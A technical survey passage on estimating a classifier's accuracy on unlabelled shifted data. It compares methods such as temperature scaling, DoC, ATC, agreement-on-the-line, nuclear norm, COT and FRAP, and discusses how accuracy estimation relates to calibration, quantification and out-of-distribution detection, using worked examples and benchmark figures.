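A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the earlier example, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence for the sharp cat, whose logits were 4 and 1, from 0.95 to 0.82, and for the blurred cat from 0.60 to 0.55. The predicted class never changes, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order.

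An engineer chooses $T$ using labelled source images held out from training. The usual method minimises the classifier's loss on those images. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, instead pick the $T$ at which average confidence is closest to the known accuracy. On FMoW, temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence from 33.53 points to 12.84. The remaining error is large because a network calibrated on source data is seldom calibrated on new data.

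### Two ways to use known source accuracy

Difference of Confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the accuracy on labelled source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{DoC}} = a_{\text{source}} - \left( \bar{c}_{\text{source}} - \bar{c}_{\text{target}} \right)$$

Here $a_{\text{source}}$ is the accuracy on held-out source data, and the two $\bar{c}$ terms are the average confidences on source and target. If average confidence is ten points lower on the target than on the source, the estimated accuracy is ten points lower too.

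Rearranging the DoC formula gives $\bar{c}_{\text{target}} + (a_{\text{source}} - \bar{c}_{\text{source}})$, which is the average confidence on the target plus a constant that makes the estimate correct on the source. If temperature scaling makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the source, the constant is zero and DoC is identical to average confidence. In practice, the two estimators give nearly the same results after temperature scaling.

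Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidences. It first finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of the $M$ held-out source inputs with a confidence above $t$ equals the source accuracy. It then applies the same threshold to the target:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[c(x_j^{\text{source}}) > t\big] = a_{\text{source}}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[c(x_i) > t\big]$$

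Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier labels 900 of 1,000 held-out source images correctly, with an average confidence of 0.95. Exactly 900 of the 1,000 images have a confidence above 0.80, so $t = 0.80$. The classifier then labels ten foggy photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.61.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.40 / 10 | 84% |
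| DoC | 0.90 − (0.95 − 0.84) | 79% |
| ATC | 6 of 10 above 0.80 | 60% |

ATC gives the lowest estimate because it counts each of the last four photographs as a whole error, whereas average confidence counts the photograph with confidence 0.78 as only 0.22 of an error. If the classifier is right about six photographs, ATC's estimate is exact. If it is right about eight, DoC's estimate is off by one point. The confidences alone are not enough to determine how many it got right. ATC does not need to identify individual mistakes, because its estimate is exact whenever the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it.

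Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues point out that temperature scaling, DoC and ATC each add an adjustable quantity to the confidence calculation, set it so that the estimate matches the known accuracy on labelled source data, and then keep it fixed on the target data. None of these methods provides a way to check whether that setting is still right for the target data.

ATC also works with scores other than the top probability. Garg and colleagues tried negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so with a threshold of −0.8, ATC would count the first as correct and the second as wrong. With only two classes, both scores give the same estimate because they rank the inputs in the same order. Temperature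 scaling would lower the 84% in the table, but it would also preserve this order and so leave ATC's 60% unchanged.

### A second classifier in place of labels

One can also compare the classifier's answers with those of a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start. The share of target inputs on which the two networks agree then serves as the estimate:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_i'\big]$$

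Generalised disagreement equality (GDE) estimates the error rate on a test set from how often two separately trained networks disagree on it. It is named after the finding that, on source data, pairs of networks can disagree about as often as each one is wrong. The method needs no labels beyond those used in training, but training the second network doubles the training compute.

The rate at which two classifiers agree need not equal their accuracy. Suppose two cat-and-dog classifiers are each wrong on 20% of the images. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree on 60% of the images if they share no mistakes and on 100% if they share all of them. Agreement equals their accuracy of 80% only if exactly half of each classifier's mistakes are shared. Fog that makes both classifiers mistake the same cats for dogs would raise their agreement and lower their accuracy.

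*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement more cautiously. Its starting point is an earlier observation about large groups of models: on many shifts, their accuracy on the target lies close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the source. Fitting that line would require target labels. But the agreement between pairs of models often follows a line as well, with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

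$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{target}}) = a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}) = a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that a straight line fits better. An engineer measures agreement on source and target for every pair of models, fits $a$ and $b$, and uses them to estimate each model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, a source accuracy of 90% gives an estimated target accuracy of 77%.

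The mean absolute error was at most 2% on datasets where the pattern holds. This low error depends largely on that condition, which an engineer can test without labels by checking whether the agreements lie on a line. The agreements do not lie on a line for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with the same source accuracy had very different accuracies on the new hospital's slides, so no line could have predicted their accuracy there.

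Disagreement can also provide an upper bound on error instead of a best guess. An engineer trains a second classifier to agree with the first on source data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the target. If the two still disagree little on the target, the first one's error is probably small. The bound is the source error, plus a correction for sample size, plus the extra disagreement on the target. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed that the two training goals conflict wherever source and target inputs overlap, and they obtained better estimates by accounting for the overlap.

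The bound's validity depends on how well the hostile classifier is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor training objective can lead to an underestimate of the possible disagreement. The bound then looks tighter, but the true error may exceed it.

### Learning the relation from corrupted images

Regression takes a statistic that tends to move with accuracy and learns the relation from examples. Deng and Zheng, who posed the estimation task, used this approach. An engineer takes labelled source images and applies blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at several strengths. The labels remain known, so the classifier's accuracy on each corrupted set is known too. The engineer computes the statistic $q$ on every set, fits a line, and applies it to the unlabelled target:

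$$\hat{a} = w \, q_{\text{target}} + b$$

Suppose the statistic is average confidence, and the fitted line passes through one set with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 85%, and another with 0.70 and 55%. The line is then $\hat{a} = 1.5q - 0.5$, which gives an estimated accuracy of 76% for the ten foggy photographs, whose average confidence is 0.84. Regression can fit a steeper line than DoC, which has a fixed slope of 1, when accuracy falls faster than confidence.

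The line is useful only if the real change resembles the artificial ones. Garg and colleagues tested this on LIVING-17, which groups narrower ImageNet classes into 17 broad classes of living things. They fitted a line for DoC on corrupted and naturally changed images of the narrower classes seen in training, then applied it to unseen narrower classes within the same broad classes. The line reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC, which needed no corrupted sets, had an error of 10.22.

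More recent versions replace the single statistic and the straight line. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) computes several descriptors of how a model's outputs differ between its training data and the target, and trains an evaluator to estimate performance from them. It also aims to give an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. This would help anyone deciding whether to keep a system in service, since an estimate of 76% is of little use if the true figure could easily be 55%.

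### Confident answers in too few classes

Average confidence, DoC and ATC reduce each input to one number and discard the predicted class. They can therefore fail badly when a classifier starts predicting only a few classes. Suppose fog makes the cat-and-dog classifier label every photograph a dog with a confidence of 0.95. If half the photographs show cats, its accuracy is 50%, but the estimate is 95% from average confidence and 100% from ATC with the earlier threshold of 0.80.

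Deng and colleagues call the missing information dispersity, meaning how widely the predictions are spread over the classes. They measure it from the whole prediction matrix $P$, which has a row of probabilities for each input and a column for each class. Class entropy is the entropy of the average row. It is highest when the average probability is the same for every class, however confident the classifier is about each image.

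The nuclear norm reflects both properties. It is the sum of the singular values of $P$, and Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

$$\text{NuclearNorm} = \frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(N, K) \cdot N}}$$

Singular values measure how much of a matrix lies along each of several independent directions. If all the rows are identical, only one singular value is nonzero, but if they are confident predictions of different classes, several are large.

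A third method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), asks how far the predictions would have to move to become certain answers with the expected class proportions. Moving a prediction costs as much as the largest change in any one class's probability, and the lowest possible average cost is the estimated error. For four photographs, with cats and dogs expected in equal numbers, the measures come out as follows:

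| Predictions for four photographs | Average confidence | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | Accuracy by COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain cats, two certain dogs | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Four certain dogs | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Four ties at 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% |

Average confidence cannot distinguish the first row from the second, and class entropy cannot distinguish the first from the third. The nuclear norm and COT are highest only for the first row. COT estimates accuracy directly, while the nuclear norm must be converted to an accuracy estimate with a fitted line. But on both measures, a classifier that confidently calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat would score the same as in the first row, even though its accuracy would be zero.

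Deng and colleagues compared twelve such measures on image classifiers, mostly using artificial corruptions. Averaged over all their settings, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. The nuclear norm's advantage was greatest on particular networks, such as ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, for which its R² on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.967, compared with 0.409 for ATC. Lines fitted to the nuclear norm on artificial corruptions also came close to the true accuracy on several real datasets, while results for ATC and DoC deviated from their lines on sketches and on photographs of objects from unusual angles.

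Rewarding spread can penalise correct predictions, because four confident predictions of "dog" are right if all four photographs show dogs. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some classes rarer than others. Once the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable. Class entropy did poorly at every level of imbalance, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable throughout. Anyone who expects very uneven classes in the new data therefore has reason to prefer these two simpler measures, or to supply the likely class proportions.

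*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* also uses optimal transport, to compare a detector's predictions with the known class proportions of its training data. Most of the estimated error rates were within 0.1 of the true ones, and the gap did not clearly grow as the proportions of predicted classes moved away from those in the training data. Average confidence was more sensitive to that shift.

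### Garg and colleagues' comparison in 2022

The evidence for ATC comes largely from the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Garg and colleagues kept each classifier fixed, applied it to many target sets, and used the target labels only to measure the error of each estimate. The image networks below are DenseNets, and the Amazon results come from a language model that predicts ratings from product reviews. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points after temperature scaling, averaged over four random seeds.

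| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | Agreement | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
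| LIVING-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row. Its error of 0.80 on the natural ImageNet shifts is surprisingly low for a method that consists of one threshold. Those shifts included sketches and new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure.

The new subpopulations in LIVING-17 are much harder, as if a classifier had learned "dog" from terriers and was then tested on spaniels. ATC's error nearly triples, even though the correct label is still on the classifier's list and the closed-set assumption holds. With an average error of 11 points, an estimate could easily fail to distinguish a system that is good enough from one that is not. On NONLIVING-26, a similar collection of objects, ATC's error on new subpopulations was 18.26 points.

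Temperature scaling usually helped, but not always. On the artificial ImageNet corruptions, it raised the error of ATC with entropy from 2.61 to 4.89 but lowered the error of ATC with the top probability from 3.34 to 2.53. Someone choosing between the two versions in advance would have had no target labels to guide the choice.

### Wider tests

Later comparisons put ATC's lead in doubt. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same estimators on classifiers saved at different stages of training. On natural ImageNet shifts, the errors were similar to the earlier ones, at 1.48 points for ATC with entropy and 5.81 for average confidence. On natural CIFAR-10 shifts, ATC's error was 12.67, slightly worse than the 11.54 of average confidence. On handwritten digits, the ranking reversed. Garg and colleagues had measured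 errors of 3.50 for ATC and 14.81 for average confidence, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues measured 13.80 and 1.97. They used a different kind of network for the digits, and the different stages of training probably mattered too. An estimator's accuracy on one classifier therefore seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent benchmarks, instead tests whether an estimator can rank many models on one unlabelled test set. It covers ten estimators, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. An estimator counts as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeds 0.7.

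Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet images, although ATC and agreement-on-the-line both reached a correlation of 0.933. None were effective on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Artificial corruptions are the most common test in this literature, so published results may make the methods look more accurate than they are.

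The results were worst for subgroups that contradict a pattern in the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training set are women and most men have dark hair. A hair-colour classifier learns to rely on the person's sex and then labels blond men as dark-haired with high confidence. When Yu and colleagues tested on blond men only, ATC's correlation was 0.392 and COT's was −0.922, so COT ranked the models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy. On chest X-rays of ill women, ATC's correlation was 0.052.

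These failures seem to come from the misleading pattern, not from testing on one group alone. Yu and colleagues also ranked models separately on each of seven object categories, which had no such pattern, and the average correlations were between 0.637 and 0.786.

Four estimators did relatively well overall: ATC, agreement-on-the-line, a version of COT with a threshold, and neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether small changes to an image alter its predicted class. They have little in common, which makes it hard to say what a reliable estimator should measure.

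On ImageNet-V2, the fresh collection of ImageNet photographs, the nuclear norm's rank correlation in the benchmark was only 0.260, compared with 0.993 for ATC. Deng and colleagues had ranked models on the same photographs and found 0.939 for the nuclear norm and 0.994 for ATC. Their pool of models was different and included vision-language models, so the nuclear norm may be more sensitive than ATC to the choice of models. It also seems better at tracking one classifier's accuracy across many test sets, where Deng and colleagues' results were strongest, than at comparing classifiers of different designs.

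Different estimators can give sharply different results for the same classifier, depending on what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compares two estimators on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Importance weighting measures performance on labelled past data but gives more weight to the kinds of user who are now common. Optimal transport here matches current users with labelled past users and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same while the recorded features changed.

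When users really had become less active, the estimated F1 score, a measure of performance between 0 and 1, was off by 0.01 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When a fault in the data pipeline had replaced half of the users' activity records with zeros, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. In each case, the unsuitable method had a larger error than assuming that performance had not changed, which gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 respectively.

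### Help from a foundation model

Every estimator so far uses evidence from the classifier under test, or from others trained for the same task. If the classifier is confidently wrong about foggy images, its outputs may contain no sign of the mistake. A foundation model, trained on large and varied data, might provide independent evidence.

Li, Zhao and colleagues use CLIP, which compares images with text and can therefore score a photograph against class names such as "cat" and "dog". Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), has four steps:

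1. CLIP scores each target image against each class name. The resulting probabilities are almost uniform, so FRAP finds the temperature that brings them closest, on average, to the tested classifier's own probabilities.
2. FRAP mixes the two sets of probabilities and gives more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image.
3. It scores the image by how well the tested classifier matches the mixture, with $s(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\hat{p}_k(x)$, where $p$ comes from the classifier and $\hat{p}$ is the mixture.
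4. It fits a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and estimates accuracy as the share of target images that score above it.

Suppose the classifier gives a foggy photo of a cat probabilities of 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog, and CLIP, after its temperature adjustment, gives 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Both models are equally confident, so the mixture is 0.5 for each class, and the score is 0.5. If CLIP had agreed with the classifier, the score would have been 0.82. A confident mistake can therefore fall below the threshold, which is impossible with ATC.

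FRAP's error averaged 6.53 points over 18 groups of target data, compared with 6.72 for COT with a threshold and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was best on only six of the 18 groups, so its small average lead over COT does not make it the safer choice for any particular dataset. Its error was 2.14 points on natural CIFAR-10 shifts but 12.42 on digits.

CLIP's knowledge accounts for less of the improvement than one might expect. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with a random reference, the average error rose only to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.32. The lowest average error in their experiments, 5.65, came from SigLIP, a similar model, at a fixed temperature. Adjusting SigLIP's temperature on the target data, which is supposed to be one of the method's strengths, raised the error to 7.32. How to choose the reference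 model and its temperature without labels is therefore still unsolved.

### Vision-language and language models

Deng and colleagues found that the usual measures also work well for estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a foundation model, when it classifies images without any training on the task. On corrupted ImageNet images, the R² for one version of CLIP was 0.930 for average confidence, 0.958 for ATC and 0.989 for the nuclear norm.

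Estimating accuracy from agreement between models takes more care with foundation models, because people usually adapt them with only a little extra training, and copies of the same model may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ. For classifiers built on CLIP and tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 14.64% of the true accuracy when the last layer started from random values, 37.01% when the training data was shuffled, and 35.85% when each copy was trained on a different subset. With shuffling or subsets, the copies agreed too often on the corrupted images, and the estimates were too high.

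The same method worked well for language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families that had received extra training on question answering. On questions about Reddit posts, its relative error was 3.61%, compared with 19.06% for ATC and 30.94% for average confidence. The comparison somewhat favours this method because it excludes shifts where the agreements did not closely follow a line. Even so, ATC was better on ImageNet-V2, at 3.02% against 8.44%. The method also fails for foundation models used without extra training, which is how most people now use language models.

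Other work estimates the performance of language models from their answers alone. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers 316 prediction tasks on tabular data, many of them about people. It finds that the distribution of a model's predicted probabilities on unlabelled data strongly indicates how well the model will do on a task. In these tasks, people with identical records can have different outcomes, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong.

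Another approach is to train a separate model to predict errors. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) predicts whether the tested model got each input wrong, then estimates accuracy as one minus the share of predicted errors. The error predictor has to work in domains it was not trained on.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) extends regression to language models. It computes a consistency rate from a model's answers to reasoning questions, without using labels. For each dataset, it fits a line relating this rate to accuracy across eleven models whose accuracy is known, then uses the line to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. The predictions were off by about 3.0 points on average, and by 2.1 to 2.8 points on the three datasets where the relation was strongest.

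That is an impressive result for a single statistic, but the method solves an easier problem than most of the methods above. Fitting the line requires the accuracies of eleven other models on the same questions, so those questions must already be labelled. The method can therefore save the work of grading a new model on an old test, but the result doesn't show how well the same line would predict accuracy on a new set of questions.

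## What each task requires of a score

A detector and an accuracy estimator can both use the same network's maximum softmax probability as a score, but a score that works perfectly for one task can be useless for the other. A detector decides about one input at a time, and each wrong decision has its own consequences, whereas an estimator only has to be right about accuracy over the whole test set.

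### Mistakes that stand and mistakes that cancel

Suppose a detector receives 900 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of aeroplanes. It wrongly flags 50 of the cats and dogs and accepts 50 of the aeroplanes. The total flagged is 100, which is the correct number of aeroplanes, so the result is good enough for someone who only wants that number. But the detector has mishandled 100 photographs. Someone has to check 50 pets unnecessarily, and 50 aeroplanes go through labelled as cats or dogs.

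Researchers in quantification, which means estimating how many items in an unlabelled set belong to each class, have worked on this difference for years. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a phone company that wants to know which customers may leave, so that it can call them, with a fast-food company that wants to know how many people like onions in cheeseburgers. Good classification requires few false positives and false negatives in total, but an accurate count only requires the two numbers to be close. The book compares a classifier that makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives with one that makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The phone company should prefer the second because it makes fewer mistakes, even though it undercounts by two and the first gives an exact count.

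False positives and false negatives rarely cancel out without a correction. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a standard linear classifier made about nine false positives for every false negative on the more common class.

### The condition behind ATC

Estimating accuracy is a counting task in which the items to count are right answers. ATC counts the answers whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ fitted on source data, so its estimate of the error rate is the share of answers below $t$. Some of those answers are right and some are wrong:

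$$\hat{e} = P(\text{right, below}) + P(\text{wrong, below})$$

The true error rate is the share of wrong answers, wherever their scores lie:

$$e = P(\text{wrong, above}) + P(\text{wrong, below})$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the term they share:

$$\hat{e} - e = P(\text{right, below}) - P(\text{wrong, above})$$

Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly. If 40 right answers score below the threshold and 40 wrong ones score above it, ATC counts 660 + 40 = 700 answers above the threshold. Its estimate of 70% is exact, even though 80 answers are on the wrong side. If 100 wrong answers score above the threshold instead of 40, ATC counts 760 and overestimates accuracy by six percentage points.

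In an appendix, Garg and colleagues put the identity above into words. They treat their method, ATC, as a second classifier that sorts the first one's answers into right and wrong. Perfect sorting would give the exact accuracy, but they consider that unrealistic. ATC instead picks the threshold at which the two kinds of sorting mistake are equally common on the source, and they expect useful estimates if the two are also equally common on the target.

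*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about counting members of a class that applies equally well to counting right answers. Of 1,500 answers, 1,000 are right, and 170 of these fall below the threshold, while 170 of the 500 wrong answers lie above it. The threshold sorts only 77% of the answers correctly, but the two kinds of error cancel, so exactly 1,000 answers lie above it and the count is perfect. The errors may no longer cancel on other data, even if the scores behave exactly as before.

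If the classifier gets only 500 of the 1,500 right, while 17% of right answers still fall below the threshold and 34% of wrong ones still lie above it, the number of answers above the threshold becomes 415 + 340 = 755. ATC would then estimate accuracy at 50%, but the true accuracy is 33%.

In general, write $\alpha$ for the share of right answers below the threshold, $\beta$ for the share of wrong answers above it, and $a$ for the true accuracy. ATC's estimate is

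$$\hat{a} = \beta + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,a .$$

In the example, $1 - \alpha - \beta$ is 0.49, so the estimate falls only about half as far as the accuracy does. If the score separated correct from incorrect predictions perfectly, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would be zero and the estimate would follow accuracy exactly. If the score were random, $1 - \alpha - \beta$ would be zero and ATC would estimate the source accuracy for every test set. A weak score can therefore give an accurate estimate on data like the source, because its errors cancel, but the estimate can follow changes in accuracy only if the score separates correct from incorrect predictions.

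Real shifts usually change $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as well. Fog that causes more errors may also reduce the model's confidence in its remaining right answers, which pushes more of them below the threshold and lowers the estimate. This may partly explain why ATC often does better than the formula with fixed shares suggests.

Garg and colleagues also construct a simple case in which the share of scores below the threshold still matches the error rate when the test data change. Their classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right class and another that only tends to accompany it, as an indoor background might accompany cats. It makes mistakes only on photographs with a misleading background, and only those photographs score below the threshold. If half of that group is misclassified and half scores below the threshold, increasing the group from 20% to 60% of the photographs lowers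 both the true accuracy and the estimate from 90% to 70%.

However, the photographs within the group must stay the same. If the reliable feature loses enough of its highest values, the group loses some of its right answers below the threshold but none of its wrong answers above it, and ATC overestimates accuracy.

Mistakes can also cancel between classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Temperature scaling matched average confidence to overall accuracy, but the network remained overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes, the existing estimators were off by 27.0 points on average. Giving each class its own temperature or threshold reduced the average error to 21.7 points, which is still very poor.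 Across three classification tasks and 197 shifts, the same change reduced ATC's error from 4.38 points to 3.50.

### An exact estimate from a useless score

The same 1,000 photographs, with 700 right answers, show how far apart separation and estimation can be. Consider two invented scores:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.5 |
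| Separated | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.963 | 1.0 |

The average of the constant score equals the accuracy exactly. But the score is the same for every photograph, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or photographs of cats from photographs of aeroplanes.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfectly calibrated classifier need not be accurate, and that calibration holds only for a particular distribution. If fog reduces the accuracy to 50%, the accuracy estimate from the constant score is still 70%.

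The separated score, by contrast, ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its average is 26 points too high. When accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the average falls by only 0.9 points, so DoC, which subtracts the fall in confidence from the source accuracy, would miss nearly all of the change. ATC with a threshold of 0.95 would estimate both accuracies exactly. How well this score works for estimating accuracy therefore depends on the estimator.

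Moreo proves that, with two classes, a tool that could calibrate a classifier perfectly on any unlabelled set would also make it possible to compute the classifier's exact accuracy on that set. The proof divides the set by predicted class, calibrates each part separately, and adds up the resulting probabilities that the predictions are right. Conversely, a tool that gave the exact accuracy on any set would make perfect calibration possible.

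Such a tool would also have to be exact on very small sets. For a single photograph, it would return 100% or 0%, which would reveal whether the model's answer was right. Real estimators have to be right only about the whole test set. This is a far weaker requirement, and it is the only reason they can benefit when errors on individual photographs cancel out.

### Rescaling the scores

Detection needs a score that ranks inputs well. Accuracy estimation needs a calibrated score if it uses average confidence, but not if it uses ATC.

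Cubing every source and target score turns 0.99 into 0.970 and 0.90 into 0.729. The order stays the same, so every AUROC does too. Average confidence drops from 96.3% to 89.8%. But if an engineer refits ATC's threshold on the cubed source scores, the new threshold divides the photographs as before, and the estimate remains 70%. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also leaves AUROC and the refitted ATC estimate unchanged.

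Temperature scaling always preserves the order of top probabilities when there are two classes, but it can change the order when there are three. A photograph with logits of 10, 9 and 0 gets a top probability of 0.73, and one with logits of 2, 0 and 0 gets 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.62 and 0.58, so the first photograph now ranks higher. Garg and colleagues' results fit this. For a two-class task, sorting online comments into toxic and harmless, they report the same error, 7.14 points, for all versions of ATC. On natural shifts of a 200-class version of ImageNet, temperature scaling cut ATC's error from 4.37 points to 2.04 when ATC used the top probability as its score.

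A change that affects only the target scores is another matter. Let the separated score fall by 0.1 on every target photograph, to 0.89 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones, while the threshold stays at 0.95. The ranking is still perfect and the AUROC is still 1.0, but no photograph exceeds the threshold, so ATC estimates the accuracy at zero. Average confidence falls to 86.3% and happens to get closer to the truth. (The statistic that Peng and colleagues compute from a test set's energies would not respond to a common shift in those energies.)

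A threshold of 0.85 would make ATC's estimate correct. But to find that threshold, the engineer would have to know that 70% of the target answers are right, which is what ATC is supposed to estimate.

A detector in use has the same weakness. With its threshold fixed at 0.95, it would flag all 1,000 photographs. AUROC doesn't reflect this failure because it compares scores only with each other, not with a fixed threshold. Published detection results can therefore make a score look more robust than it would be in use. Mean absolute error, which is used to evaluate accuracy estimators, does include any error caused by a threshold that doesn't suit the new data.

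### Which pairs a score must order

Detecting new classes requires a score that ranks inputs from known classes above inputs from new ones, whether or not the classifier labels the known-class inputs correctly. ATC makes the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a known class, and it benefits from a score that ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. Three more invented scores show how these demands can agree or conflict. In all three examples, the classifier labels 70% of the known-class inputs correctly.

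| Score | Known, right | Known, wrong | Unknown | AUROC, known against unknown | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Score B is ideal for ATC and mediocre for detection. Score C is ideal for detection but gives ATC no information about which answers are right. The GRAM detector resembles score C. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, it separated unfamiliar images equally well from correctly labelled and mislabelled ones. Score A meets both demands, but detection needs a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, and ATC needs one between 0.6 and 0.9. A detector that used ATC's threshold would flag every known input that the classifier got wrong.

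Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability to find both mistakes and out-of-distribution inputs, but treated these as two problems. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that later methods mostly addressed one of these problems and were tested on benchmarks specific to it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that even perfect detection of new classes misses some of a classifier's mistakes. A detector that accepts every input resembling the training data also accepts those the classifier gets wrong.

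Training can improve one ordering while worsening the other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the usual way and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at identifying handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and digits look nothing like CIFAR-100's photographs, so it shows that the conflict can happen but not how common it is.

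To fix this, they use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. With the best thresholds for a given test set, this does at least as well as either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to reject nothing is the same as using only the other score. In their experiments, adding a dedicated detection score to the maximum softmax probability helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but made little difference when they were similar.

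### What a larger test set can correct

An estimator combines many inputs, and it is natural to hope that a large enough test set will average its errors away. This works for random errors but not for bias. For each input, let $d$ be the score minus 1 if the answer is right, and the score minus 0 if it is wrong. The error of average confidence on a test set is the average of $d$. If the $N$ inputs are independent draws from the target distribution, the expected squared error is

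$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{a} - a)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $b$ is the mean of $d$ across the target distribution and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. For the constant score, $b$ is zero and $\sigma$ is 0.46. The typical error is therefore 4.6 points with 100 photographs and 0.46 points with 10,000. For the separated score, the random part shrinks in nearly the same way, from 4.2 points to 0.42, but the bias of 26.3 points doesn't change. A million photographs would only make the wrong answer more precise.

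Labels avoid this problem. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) gives the standard proof that accuracy measured on a random labelled sample is unbiased, with a variance inversely proportional to the sample size. At a true accuracy of 70%, 100 labelled target photographs give a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. In this example, they would be far more useful for estimating accuracy than a million unlabelled ones.

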